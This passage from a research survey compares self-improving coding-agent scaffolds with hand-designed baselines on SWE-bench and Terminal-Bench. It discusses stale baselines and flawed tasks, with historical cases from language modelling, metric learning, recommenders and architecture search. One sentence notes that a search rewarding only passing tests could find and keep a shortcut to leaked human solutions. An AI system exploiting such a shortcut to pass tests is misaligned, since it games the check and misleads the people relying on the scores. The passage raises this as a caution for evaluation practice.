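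The discovered agent also draws on the agents it competes with. In the first round, a separate agent uses public material about coding agents to write a few reusable instructions for the new scaffold. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the result partly a recombination of hand-made designs.

### AutoSaddler, Meta-Harness and an expert-tuned agent

In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a system that analyzes failures on small batches of training tasks, edits the scaffold, and tries promising edits on a separate development set. They then test the version with the best development score on tasks not used in the search. Claude Opus 4.6 is the model throughout. They ran one search per method and ran each resulting agent three times on the test tasks.

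The Terminal-Bench 2.0 comparison used 40 tasks, and Terminus 2 was the starting agent. It included Terminus KIRA, an agent that experts at KRAFTON AI and Ludo Robotics had tuned for this benchmark. It also included GEPA, which rewrites only the system prompt, and Meta-Harness.

| Agent, all with Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean of three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 (hand-designed, starting agent) | 40.0% | 0.0 |
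| GEPA | 42.5% | 2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | 43.3% | 5.8 |
| Terminus KIRA (hand-designed, expert-tuned) | 47.5% | 2.5 |
| AutoSaddler, iteration 34 | 50.0% | 0.0 |

AutoSaddler leads the expert-tuned agent, Terminus KIRA, by 2.5 points, which is one task in 40. With so few tasks, the score of each run can be worked out from the mean and standard deviation. AutoSaddler solved 20 tasks in every run. Terminus KIRA solved 18, 19 and 20, so its best run equalled AutoSaddler's, and Meta-Harness solved 16, 16 and 20. AutoSaddler's earlier scaffold, from iteration 2, averaged 45.0%, behind Terminus KIRA.

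The standard deviations describe repeated runs of one finished agent. They don't include variation between searches, which Park and colleagues measured on a different benchmark, GAIA2, a set of assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone. Their main search raised the default agent's score from 53.0% to 62.0%, and an independent second search reached 58.6%. That 3.4-point difference is larger than AutoSaddler's lead over Terminus KIRA, so a second search on Terminal-Bench could easily have reversed their order.

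On this evidence, Meta-Harness improved on Terminus 2 but did not catch up with Terminus KIRA. A competing team did the rerun, and the method may do better when its developers run it. Park and colleagues gave it the training and development tasks together because it has no built-in way to use a development set. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, Meta-Harness solved 35.3% of tasks, compared with 37.3% for its starting agent. Xu and colleagues had also found that Meta-Harness often failed to improve working agents.

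The scores from Park and colleagues and from Lin and colleagues are not comparable, although both come from Terminal-Bench 2. Terminus 2 solved 40.0% of tasks in one paper and 62.9% in the other. The models and task sets differ, and the time limits may too, so we cannot tell from these scores whether AHE or AutoSaddler is better.

The result on SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder software tasks, is stronger. AutoSaddler solved 46.9% of 237 tasks from three projects that the search had not used, against 37.3% for SWE-agent, the starting agent. The paper's main text gives the gain as 8.4 points, but the two scores differ by 9.6. Even if each agent had only a single run, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

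However, the improvement is uneven. About three quarters of it comes from one project, Ansible, where the score rose from 40.6% to 58.0%. On Element-web, AutoSaddler gained only 2.4 points and finished behind GEPA. GEPA scored 42.5% overall, so rewriting the prompt alone achieved more than half of the gain. SWE-agent is also a representative agent here. A scaffold that experts had tuned for SWE-bench Pro, as Terminus KIRA's developers tuned theirs for Terminal-Bench, might have closed some of the gap.

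### Lead, parity or neither

When there is a hand-designed agent to compare against, a discovered agent's gain can be split into the points needed to match that agent and any points beyond it. AutoSaddler gained 10 points on Terminal-Bench, of which 7.5 brought it level with the hand-designed Terminus KIRA and 2.5 put it ahead. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine needed 31 points to match its hand-designed reference and finished 1 point short. AHE needed 2.2 points to match Codex and finished 5.1 points ahead, though this was measured on the tasks used in its search.

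In the table below, a result counts as a lead if the discovered agent beat a hand-designed one by more than noise can easily explain, or if the researchers report a lead without enough detail to judge the noise. It counts as parity if the difference is within the noise. If there is no hand-designed agent on the same model to compare against, the result counts as neither, unless the researchers claim parity across models.

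| Result | Hand-designed reference | Gap (points) | Scored on search tasks? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands, best checked open agent | −1.0 | yes | parity |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | aider, representative agent | positive | partly | lead under pass@1, if the models match |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | none | – | yes | neither |
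| Huxley-Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini | mini-SWE-agent | +1.6 | at least partly | parity |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5 mini | SWE-agent, best checked agent | positive | some overlap | reported lead |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5 | best checked agents, models may differ | about 0 | some overlap | parity |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, all benchmarks | none on the same model | – | partly | neither |
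| AHE, Terminal-Bench 2 | Codex, representative agent | +5.1 | yes | parity |
| AHE, SWE-bench Verified | none | – | no | neither |
| Meta-Harness, rerun on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus KIRA, expert-tuned | −4.2 | no | parity at best |
| AutoSaddler, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus KIRA, expert-tuned | +2.5 | no | parity |
| AutoSaddler, SWE-bench Pro | SWE-agent, representative agent | +9.6 | no | lead |

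Only AutoSaddler's result on SWE-bench Pro combines a clear lead, the same model for both agents, and tasks that the search never used. In this case the starting agent was also the hand-designed reference, so the whole gain counts as a lead over it.

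## How fast agent baselines go out of date

A lead over a hand-designed agent applies only to the version and model tested, as of the date of the comparison. That agent's published score stays fixed while other developers keep improving their agents, so a strong baseline can become a weak one.

Agent baselines go out of date when a company releases a better model or when someone writes a better scaffold for existing models. A self-improvement run that keeps its model frozen competes only with better scaffolds, so it matters which of the two changes made a reference agent outdated.

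### Telling the two clocks apart

Write S(m, s) for the score of model m in scaffold s. If an old agent combines m₀ with s₀ and a new one combines m₁ with s₁, the difference between them splits into two steps:

S(m₁, s₁) − S(m₀, s₀) = [S(m₁, s₀) − S(m₀, s₀)] + [S(m₁, s₁) − S(m₁, s₀)].

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the model while keeping the old scaffold, and the second measures the effect of then changing the scaffold. Changing the scaffold first gives a different split if the new scaffold helps one model more than the other, so a full account needs scores for all four combinations of model and scaffold.

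The leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team, has four such scores on the same 50 tasks.

| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose scaffold | 26% | 34% |
| SWE-agent | 50% | 68% |

The best pair of model and scaffold leads the worst by 42 points. If the model is changed first, it accounts for 8 of those points and the scaffold for 34, but if the scaffold is changed first, the model accounts for 18 and the scaffold for 24. Each score comes from a single run, and the standard error of a difference is 9 or 10 points, so the disagreement between the two splits could be noise. SWE-agent has a clear advantage with either model.

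Those two scaffolds date from about the same time, so the table illustrates the method but doesn't show how quickly scaffolds improve. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that, by August 2024, GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant text for the model to 28.3% with a newer one called CodeR. Changing the scaffold alone raised the model's score tenfold.

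*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives later cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with custom scaffolding. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in Brand and Denain's set-up, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. They also found that some models often failed to call the tools they were given, which ended the attempt, so a scaffold can seem more outdated than it is because it suits one model poorly.

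A baseline can also score lower partly because it is slow. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2 under Terminal-Bench's normal time limits. Most of the gap disappeared when the limits were up to 32 times as long. With GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 was therefore behind mainly in speed, and a paper that reported only the first comparison would have made it look much less capable than it was.

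Which model appears to be ahead can depend on the scaffold. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 beats GPT-5.5 by 80.4% to 78.2% when both run in Terminus 2. When each runs in its own company's scaffold, GPT-5.5 leads by 83.4% to 83.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so neither lead is conclusive.

### SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 97%

The table below shows published scores at or near the top of SWE-bench Verified over time. Most rows are for Anthropic's models, which led the benchmark for most of its history, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

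| Date | Model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | 33.2% |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Anthropic's, two tools | 49% |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 | 53.0% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's, standard | 62.3% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's, custom | 70.2% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's | 72.7% |
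| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's | 80.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's | 81.4% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | not given | 87.6% |
| By September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.0% |

The figures from May 2025 to February 2026 come from Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's announcements. The April 2026 figure is the least certain, because it comes from Codesota's *SWE-bench*, an aggregator that misdates a major event in the benchmark's history.

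The top score rose by 37 points in the first six months and by 11 points in the next twelve. A reference agent from August 2024 was out of date within a few months. One from August 2025, when the top score was 74.9%, was still within 7 points of the top score six months later. When scores are high, though, the gap in points understates how out of date an agent is. The share of tasks failed fell from 19.1% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 3.0% with Claude Opus 5.

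The series mixes the effects of model and scaffold changes, since both change together in most rows. Only two pairs of neighbouring rows use the same model. Moving from Anthropic's scaffold to OpenHands added 4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and custom scaffolding added 8 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Published scores for the same baseline also differ by smaller amounts. Keenable gives 63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's standard result, not 62.3%, probably because Anthropic ran only 489 of the 500 tasks, as Epoch AI's SWE-bench page notes. Counting the missing tasks as failures gives 63.7 × 489 / 500 = 62.3. For GPT-4o in Agentless, OpenAI reported 33.2% from a single run with default or documented settings, while *Satori-SWE* quotes 38.8%. Using the lower figure as a baseline would make a self-improvement paper's reported gain 5.6 points larger.

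### OpenHands as a moving reference

Zhang and colleagues used OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which scored 53.0%, as the SWE-bench reference for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Later OpenHands agents scored far higher. In OpenLM's *SWE-bench*, an unofficial table, OpenHands reaches 72.6% with Grok 4 and 72.5% with GPT-5 at high reasoning, in entries dated July and August 2025. With Claude Opus 4.5 it reached 79.0%. A claim that an agent matches OpenHands can therefore mean a score of 53% or 79%, depending on the year.

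These scores don't show how much OpenHands itself improved, because OpenLM doesn't list scaffold versions. The dates it lists match the models' releases, so they may not be the dates of the runs. GPT-5 reached 65.0% at medium reasoning in the short mini-SWE-agent, which suggests that newer models account for much of the rise. Running CodeAct v2.1 with a 2025 model, and a 2025 version of OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), would show how much of the rise came from OpenHands. The second run is probably no longer possible, because Anthropic retired that model from its API in October 2025.

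### How publication adds to the delay

A search takes weeks, the paper follows months later, and peer review takes months more. Zhang and colleagues used models from late 2024 and early 2025, and they took their SWE-bench reference from the leaderboard of 16 April 2025. Their preprint appeared in May 2025 and the conference version in 2026.

The main search took about two weeks, so it explains little of the delay. By the time of the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had replaced the model used for the search, and it had scored 70.2% with custom scaffolding three months earlier. By February 2026, the best score was 81.4%, about 28 points above the OpenHands entry's 53.0%. The claim of parity with the best checked open agent was accurate for April 2025, the date Zhang and colleagues printed, but it does not hold for 2026.

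SWE-bench Pro, the harder successor benchmark, went through the same process faster. Its paper, *SWE-Bench Pro*, appeared in September 2025 and was a poster at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. The best model in the paper, GPT-5, scored 23.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a top score of 80.3% on the benchmark's public tasks eight months after that result.

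Not all of that 57-point rise came from better models. After launch, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* published initial reruns with no cost cap and a 250-turn limit, in which GPT-5 at high reasoning scored 36.3%. The current table in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists it at 41.8%, although the text on the same page still lists GPT-5 at 23.3%. If the model is otherwise the same, looser limits and a higher reasoning setting account for up to a third of the rise. A new agent compared with the 23.3% score would also get credit for that third.

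### When the benchmark itself changes

The benchmark is a third reason baselines go out of date. Its tasks may turn out to be faulty, its solutions may leak into training data, and its software may stop working.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the first two problems. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests also cover two others.

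OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised solutions. Each could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It had some motive to drop a test on which a rival usually led, but it published examples that anyone can check, including one that shows memorisation by its own model.

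The audit makes the latest scores in the series hard to interpret. If no agent could pass the roughly 82 flawed tasks, which make up 16% of the benchmark, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%. If its run covered all 500 tasks, it failed only about 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. The model may have guessed the unstated requirements or remembered them from training, or someone may have repaired the tasks. Epoch AI says that the benchmark's developers have fixed many set-up problems over time. Whichever explanations apply, the 13 points above 84% are poor evidence of programming ability. Vals AI, which produced the 97.0% score, now labels the benchmark as archived.

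In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as well. It estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, based on an automated review that found 200 broken tasks and human reviewers who found 249. According to the vendor Morph's *SWE-Bench Pro* page, Scale released a second version in September 2026 with 642 validated tasks, though Scale's own page does not mention it.

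The one clear lead over a hand-designed agent found so far is AutoSaddler's 46.9% on SWE-bench Pro, against 37.3% for SWE-agent. Broken tasks probably don't explain the lead, because both agents faced the same ones. SWE-agent's age is a bigger concern. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind both agents, scores 51.9% on Scale's leaderboard with mini-SWE-agent, a short scaffold. The tasks and reasoning settings differ, so this doesn't show that mini-SWE-agent would have beaten them. Running mini-SWE-agent on AutoSaddler's 237 test tasks would show whether SWE-agent was still a strong reference.

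### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1

Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired their benchmark instead of retiring it. Terminal-Bench (2025) introduced version 2.0 in November 2025, partly because some tasks in the first version were unreliable. One task asked the agent to download a YouTube video, but YouTube's defences against automated downloads kept changing, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next.

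Six months later, the Terminal-Bench maintainers had to repair 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. According to their release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026), some tasks depended on outside software or websites that had changed, some gave too little time or memory for a valid solution, and some had instructions that did not match their tests. One task's instructions specified PostgreSQL, but its tests expected Spark SQL, a different database language.

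Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958), and no agent moved by more than three places. The scores did change, by up to 12 points, and followed this line on average:

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0.

An agent that scored 70% on version 2.0 should therefore score about 75% on version 2.1 without any improvement to the agent. This estimate can't replace a rerun, because the effect was uneven. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, while the two weakest agents scored lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones, which weak agents rarely solve either before or after the repair.

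AHE, the system that evolved a scaffold for GPT-5.4, provides an independent check on the line. Its starting agent scored 69.7% on Terminal-Bench 2 in Lin and colleagues' paper. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.3% for the same agent with GPT-5.4 on version 2.1, close to the 74.6% that the line predicts. The two papers' settings may also differ, but the 5.6-point difference is larger than AHE's reported 5.1-point lead over Codex. If someone compared a new agent on version 2.1 with a baseline score copied from version 2.0, the version change alone could produce a lead of that size.

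Version 2.1 also went out of date quickly. The maintainers released version 4.0 in August 2026, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page is now marked "Archived". The best score on that page is 87.4%, for GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

### What an old baseline can still support

An old baseline can still support a claim that an agent improved while using the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised the score of an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) from 20% to 50% on 200 tasks, and later models and scaffolds don't change that result. The difference is evidence about the search method because both agents were tested on the same tasks under the same conditions.

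Faulty tasks weaken this kind of evidence less than one might expect. If a share f of the tasks fails whatever the agent does, then

measured gain = (1 − f) × gain on the sound tasks.

With f = 0.16, a measured gain of 30 points corresponds to about 36 points on the sound tasks, so the faulty tasks make the improvement look smaller. Leaked solutions are a more serious problem. Both agents use the same model, which has memorized the same solutions, but a scaffold that makes several attempts may give the model more chances to reproduce one. Epoch AI deletes each project's later history from the test environment because an agent could otherwise find the human solution there. A search that rewards only passing tests could find such a shortcut and keep it.

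An old baseline cannot support a claim about the current state of the art. It also can't show that a discovered feature is still useful, since a newer model may do as well without it.

### Reporting a dated baseline

Readers can judge how old a baseline is if the paper gives five facts about it. The table lists these facts for the Darwin Gödel Machine's OpenHands reference.

| Fact | OpenHands reference on SWE-bench |
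|---|---|
| Date | entry from late 2024, leaderboard as of 16 April 2025 |
| Model version and settings | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) |
| Scaffold version | CodeAct v2.1 |
| Rerun or copied | apparently the published entry, rescored on a subset |
| Benchmark version and tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 200 of 500 tasks |

The date given for a baseline should be the date it was run, because the model's release date can be months earlier. The settings should include time, cost and turn limits, as the GPT-5 reruns on SWE-bench Pro show. Saying that a score is copied warns readers that limits and task versions may differ, and does not imply poor work.

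Epoch AI keeps a dated log of changes to its SWE-bench runs, and a similar log would suit a research paper's code repository. Each entry has a version number, a description of the change and usually a statement on whether it should affect scores. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits and reran key models, whose scores improved significantly. Its default graph now leaves out results from before that date. Because all three changed at once, readers can't tell from the log which change helped, but they can see that the old and new scores aren't comparable.

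Reproducing a published score first is an easy way to check the set-up of any rerun. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reproduced OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 result in Codex before scoring other models on the benchmark. A score well below OpenAI's would probably have meant a fault in the set-up.

### Can controlled research keep up?

Researchers can object that controlled work is impossible if baselines must keep up with a changing leaderboard. An experiment has to hold the model, tasks and limits fixed while it runs, and a search that costs $22,000 can't start again with every new model. Constant updating would also favour rich laboratories and leave papers with no common reference. Even evaluating SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high reasoning on just 50 tasks cost $464, before any discount for reused input.

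The objection is right about the search, which should use one model and one set of tasks throughout, but it is weaker against the final comparison. After the search, researchers can run the starting agent, the discovered agent and one current hand-designed agent on a recent model. This takes three evaluations, while the search takes dozens. If they can't run these, they can claim only the gain over the starting agent on the same model, which the experiment has already shown.

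Leaderboards can also be out of date. Willison notes that SWE-bench's maintainers update theirs infrequently, so the top entry may already be old. If researchers choose a cut-off date before the final runs, as Zhang and colleagues did with 16 April 2025, they don't have to keep updating their baselines and can't pick the date that makes their agent look best.

Buchanan and colleagues propose that each numbered release of a benchmark fix the exact content of every task and come with a public record of changes. Researchers can then finish an experiment on the version they started with, and later researchers can rerun the old agents on the new one. An open-weight model is the safest choice because anyone can keep a copy and repeat the comparison after a company has withdrawn its commercial models.

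## Earlier fields where re-tuned baselines shrank reported progress

A baseline can go out of date, as OpenHands did, or be weak from the start because nobody put much work into it. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers in four areas of machine learning re-tuned old baselines with the care that others had given newer methods. In each area, much of the reported progress shrank or vanished. These cases don't describe the same fields today, but they give an idea of how far a neglected baseline can distort a comparison.

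### Language modelling, 2017

In the 2010s, researchers compared language models by how well they predicted each next word in a fixed text. The usual measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model gives to each word. A model with perplexity 60 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

The standard design was the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. By 2016 two newer designs had better published scores. One was the human-designed Recurrent Highway Network (RHN). The other was a recurrent cell that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates, much as a self-improvement run picks its discovered agent.

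In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned all three designs the same way. They fixed the number of parameters and let Google's automatic tuner choose the learning rate, the weight decay, the dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of the network during training) and the share of parameters used for word representations. After each batch of trials, the tuner estimates which untried settings would improve results most and tries those next. Tuning one four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

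The table gives test perplexities on Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, and on Wikitext-2, which is about twice as large. The tuned models have 24 million parameters.

| Design | Penn Treebank, best published at similar size | Penn Treebank, tuned | Wikitext-2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Cell from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

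The LSTM moved from last place to first. It improved by 10.7 points over its published score, while the RHN improved by 3.2. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it heavily, which is nearly unavoidable when developing a model. They can't rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs.

The evidence against the searched cell is weaker. Melis and colleagues tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but only one depth of each rival. They treat a difference of 1.0 as robust, and on Penn Treebank the one-layer and two-layer LSTMs beat the searched cell by only 0.2 and 0.1, which is a tie. The LSTM's lead on Wikitext-2 is clearer, which fits their suspicion that the search had fitted the cell to Penn Treebank, the dataset used to choose it.

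Re-tuning set no record on a third dataset, the character-level Enwik8. The re-tuned LSTM and RHN tied at 1.30 bits per character, which was worse than the RHN's published 1.27. Melis and colleagues trained for about a tenth as long as the RHN's inventors had.

Copying settings from one dataset to another hurt results as much as a poor design did. A one-layer LSTM reached a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with settings that suited Penn Treebank, and 65.9 with settings tuned on Wikitext-2 (lower is better). Earlier papers had obtained their Wikitext-2 results with the Penn Treebank settings.

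Papers then began to include tuned LSTMs routinely in their comparison tables. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) lists one at 57.3 on Penn Treebank, the same design after further automatic tuning at 56.3, and a variant with a richer output layer at 54.4. Language modelling soon moved to the transformer, the design behind today's large models, and the ranking of recurrent cells then mattered little in practice.

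### Metric learning, 2020

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together and different images far apart, which is useful for image search and face recognition. Methods differ mainly in the loss function, the formula that measures how badly the network has placed the images during training. Two classic losses, both from 2006, are the contrastive loss, which works on pairs of images, and the triplet loss, which compares one image with a similar one and a dissimilar one.

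Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, examined four years of papers that claimed large advances over these two. They found that researchers had often changed more than the loss:

- **Unequal networks.** A widely cited paper from 2017 used the network ResNet50, while its competitors used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already finds a correct nearest match for 48.7% of the images in CUB200, a set of bird photographs, and GoogleNet for 41.1%.
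- **Undisclosed details.** Some papers describe a simple way of cropping images, but their code uses a better one. The code of a 2019 paper keeps part of the network frozen, which its developers credit with two points on CUB200 and which their paper doesn't mention.
- **Tuning on the test set.** Most researchers had no validation set. They checked test accuracy at intervals during training, reported the highest value, and chose their settings by the same numbers.

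Reporting a discovered agent's score on its own search set is the same mistake as the last of these.

In their rerun, Musgrave and colleagues used the same pretrained network, image preparation and batch size for all 13 losses. They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, from the same family of automatic tuning methods that Melis and colleagues had used. In each round, they tested one group of settings by four-fold cross-validation on half of the image classes, training on three quarters of those classes and validating on the remaining quarter, with each quarter held out in turn. They used the other half of the classes only for the final test and averaged the results over ten training runs.

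| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Triplet loss (2006) | Best later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 68.1% | 64.2% | 67.7% |
| Cars196 | 81.8% | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1% | 72.7% | 76.2% |

The scores are the share of images whose nearest neighbour is of the right class. Many papers had claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss. In the rerun, the best later loss scored slightly below the contrastive loss on birds and beat it by a relative 4% to 5% on the other two datasets. Some of the progress was real, since the 3.7-point lead on Cars196 is much larger than the confidence intervals, which are under half a point.

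The low scores for the classic losses seem to come partly from an inefficient implementation in a 2016 paper. It drew only N/2 pairs or N/3 triplets from a batch of N images, so a batch of 32 gave 16 of the 496 possible pairs, about 3%. It also set the triplet loss's margin, which is how much further away a wrong match should be than a right one, to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later researchers cited the resulting numbers instead of running the losses themselves.

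Metric-learning papers had consistently left face-recognition losses out of their comparisons, although nothing in those losses is specific to faces. Two of these losses, CosFace and ArcFace, gave the best scores on Cars196 and Stanford Online Products.

A re-evaluation that uses the same setting for every method can also create a weak baseline. The FastAP loss was among the weakest with 32 images per batch, but it performed about as well as the others on CUB200 when Musgrave and colleagues used 256.

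Two other groups published similar re-evaluations at about the same time, though neither dealt with tuning on the test set. Musgrave and colleagues released their code, so later researchers can test a new loss under the same protocol.

### Recommender systems, 2019

A recommender system uses ratings from a user and others to predict how that user would rate a film. The classic method, matrix factorisation, represents each user and each film as a list of numbers and predicts the rating from the product of the two lists. On the MovieLens 10M benchmark, researchers train on a random 90% of the ratings and report the root-mean-square error on the rest, where lower is better.

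Between 2013 and 2017, the best reported error among new methods fell from 0.7815 to 0.7634, and all of them beat matrix factorisation. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, traced each baseline score to a team proposing a rival method. Two of the baselines, RSVD and Biased MF, are essentially the same algorithm, yet their reported errors were 0.8256 and 0.803 respectively. That difference of 0.0226 is larger than the 0.0181 improvement among the new methods over four years.

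Rendle and colleagues then ran the old methods themselves. Plain matrix factorisation had an error of 0.7720. Its Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible sets of numbers, had a published error of 0.8197, among the worst in the table. They reduced this to 0.7633, level with the best new method. When they added information that competitors had used a decade earlier, such as the date of a rating and which films a user had watched, the error fell to 0.7485.

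The published experiments had most of the safeguards that reviewers ask for, including a public dataset, a simple protocol, and several available implementations of the baselines. None of this exposed the error, because rerunning someone's code confirms the reported number but doesn't show whether the run was well configured.

Significance tests also don't detect poorly tuned baselines. One team reported that the Bayesian baseline's score had a standard deviation of 0.0004 between runs of the same set-up. The published score was 0.0564 worse than the method could achieve, a gap about 140 times that standard deviation.

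Searching over settings did not protect the baselines either. Rendle and colleagues suspect that researchers often search the wrong ranges and overlook choices that never enter the search, such as whether to centre the data, shuffle it or stop training early. For their own plain matrix factorisation, they tried only eight combinations, four regularisation strengths with two learning rates. They took the ranges from settings that had worked in the Netflix Prize, a public contest that ended in 2009, and got better results than the earlier teams' searches had.

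The Netflix Prize rewarded low error regardless of method, so competitors kept working on plain matrix factorisation. Published errors for the method on the contest's leaderboard data fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985, about as much as the winning entries improved between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Researchers had no such reward for improving old methods on MovieLens 10M, because a good result with an old method is hard to publish.

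Rendle and colleagues accept that the newer methods might also improve with better tuning, so their rerun shows that the published ranking was unreliable but not which method is best. They recommend standard benchmarks on which a whole community keeps improving the baselines. By 2020, Musgrave and colleagues could cite similar critiques of recommender systems, information retrieval, network pruning and image generators.

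### Neural architecture search, 2019

Of the four fields, neural architecture search is the closest to self-improving agents. A program builds networks from a set of building blocks, tests them, uses the results to choose the next ones, and returns the best. Researchers credit the search for the resulting network, as they do for a discovered agent. The obvious baseline is random search, which builds networks from the same blocks at random, without learning from earlier results, and keeps the best.

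The best-known papers had given random search almost no computing time. The paper on ENAS, a leading method, tried one random architecture, and the paper on DARTS, a later method, tried 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS. They trained every network briefly, continued only the best quarter until they had trained four times as long, and so on. This let them test more than 300 architectures on Penn Treebank and more than 700 on CIFAR-10.

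| Method | Penn Treebank, perplexity | CIFAR-10, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as published with DARTS | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |

On Penn Treebank, DARTS led the published random baseline by 3.7 points of perplexity, but it led random search with early stopping by only 0.7. On CIFAR-10, its lead in error was 0.53 points over the published baseline and 0.27 over random search with early stopping. The published baseline's tiny budget therefore accounted for about four fifths of the lead on Penn Treebank and half of the lead on CIFAR-10.

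In the third row, all candidates reuse the weights of one large network, so ranking a candidate takes less than a minute. Its results need more caution, because Li and Talwalkar adjusted the method until it set a record among search methods on Penn Treebank and matched DARTS on CIFAR-10. With new random seeds, it scored 56.5 on Penn Treebank, and six runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92%. The early-stopping version is more reliable evidence because it ran on nearly default settings.

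In Li and Talwalkar's table, the hand-designed LSTM variant scores 54.4, better than every searched cell. They point out that its richer output layer would probably have improved the searched cells too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cell.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with the average random architecture on five image datasets, training eight searched and eight random networks for each comparison. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched networks did worse than the random ones. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from any search was 0.69 points, while a better training recipe raised the accuracy of random architectures by more than 3 points. People had designed the most popular search space so well that all 214 random architectures trained from it scored between 96.18% and 97.56%.

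Practice in neural architecture search did change. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends comparing a search with both a single random draw and a full random search, to separate the quality of the search space from that of the method. Researchers also built benchmarks with precomputed accuracies for every architecture in a space, so thorough comparisons took little compute. On one of these benchmarks, *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that random search averaged 93.66% after 2,000 trained models, against 94.18% for the best available choice. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, count more than 1,000 papers since 2020 and state that searched designs have overtaken the best human ones on many tasks.

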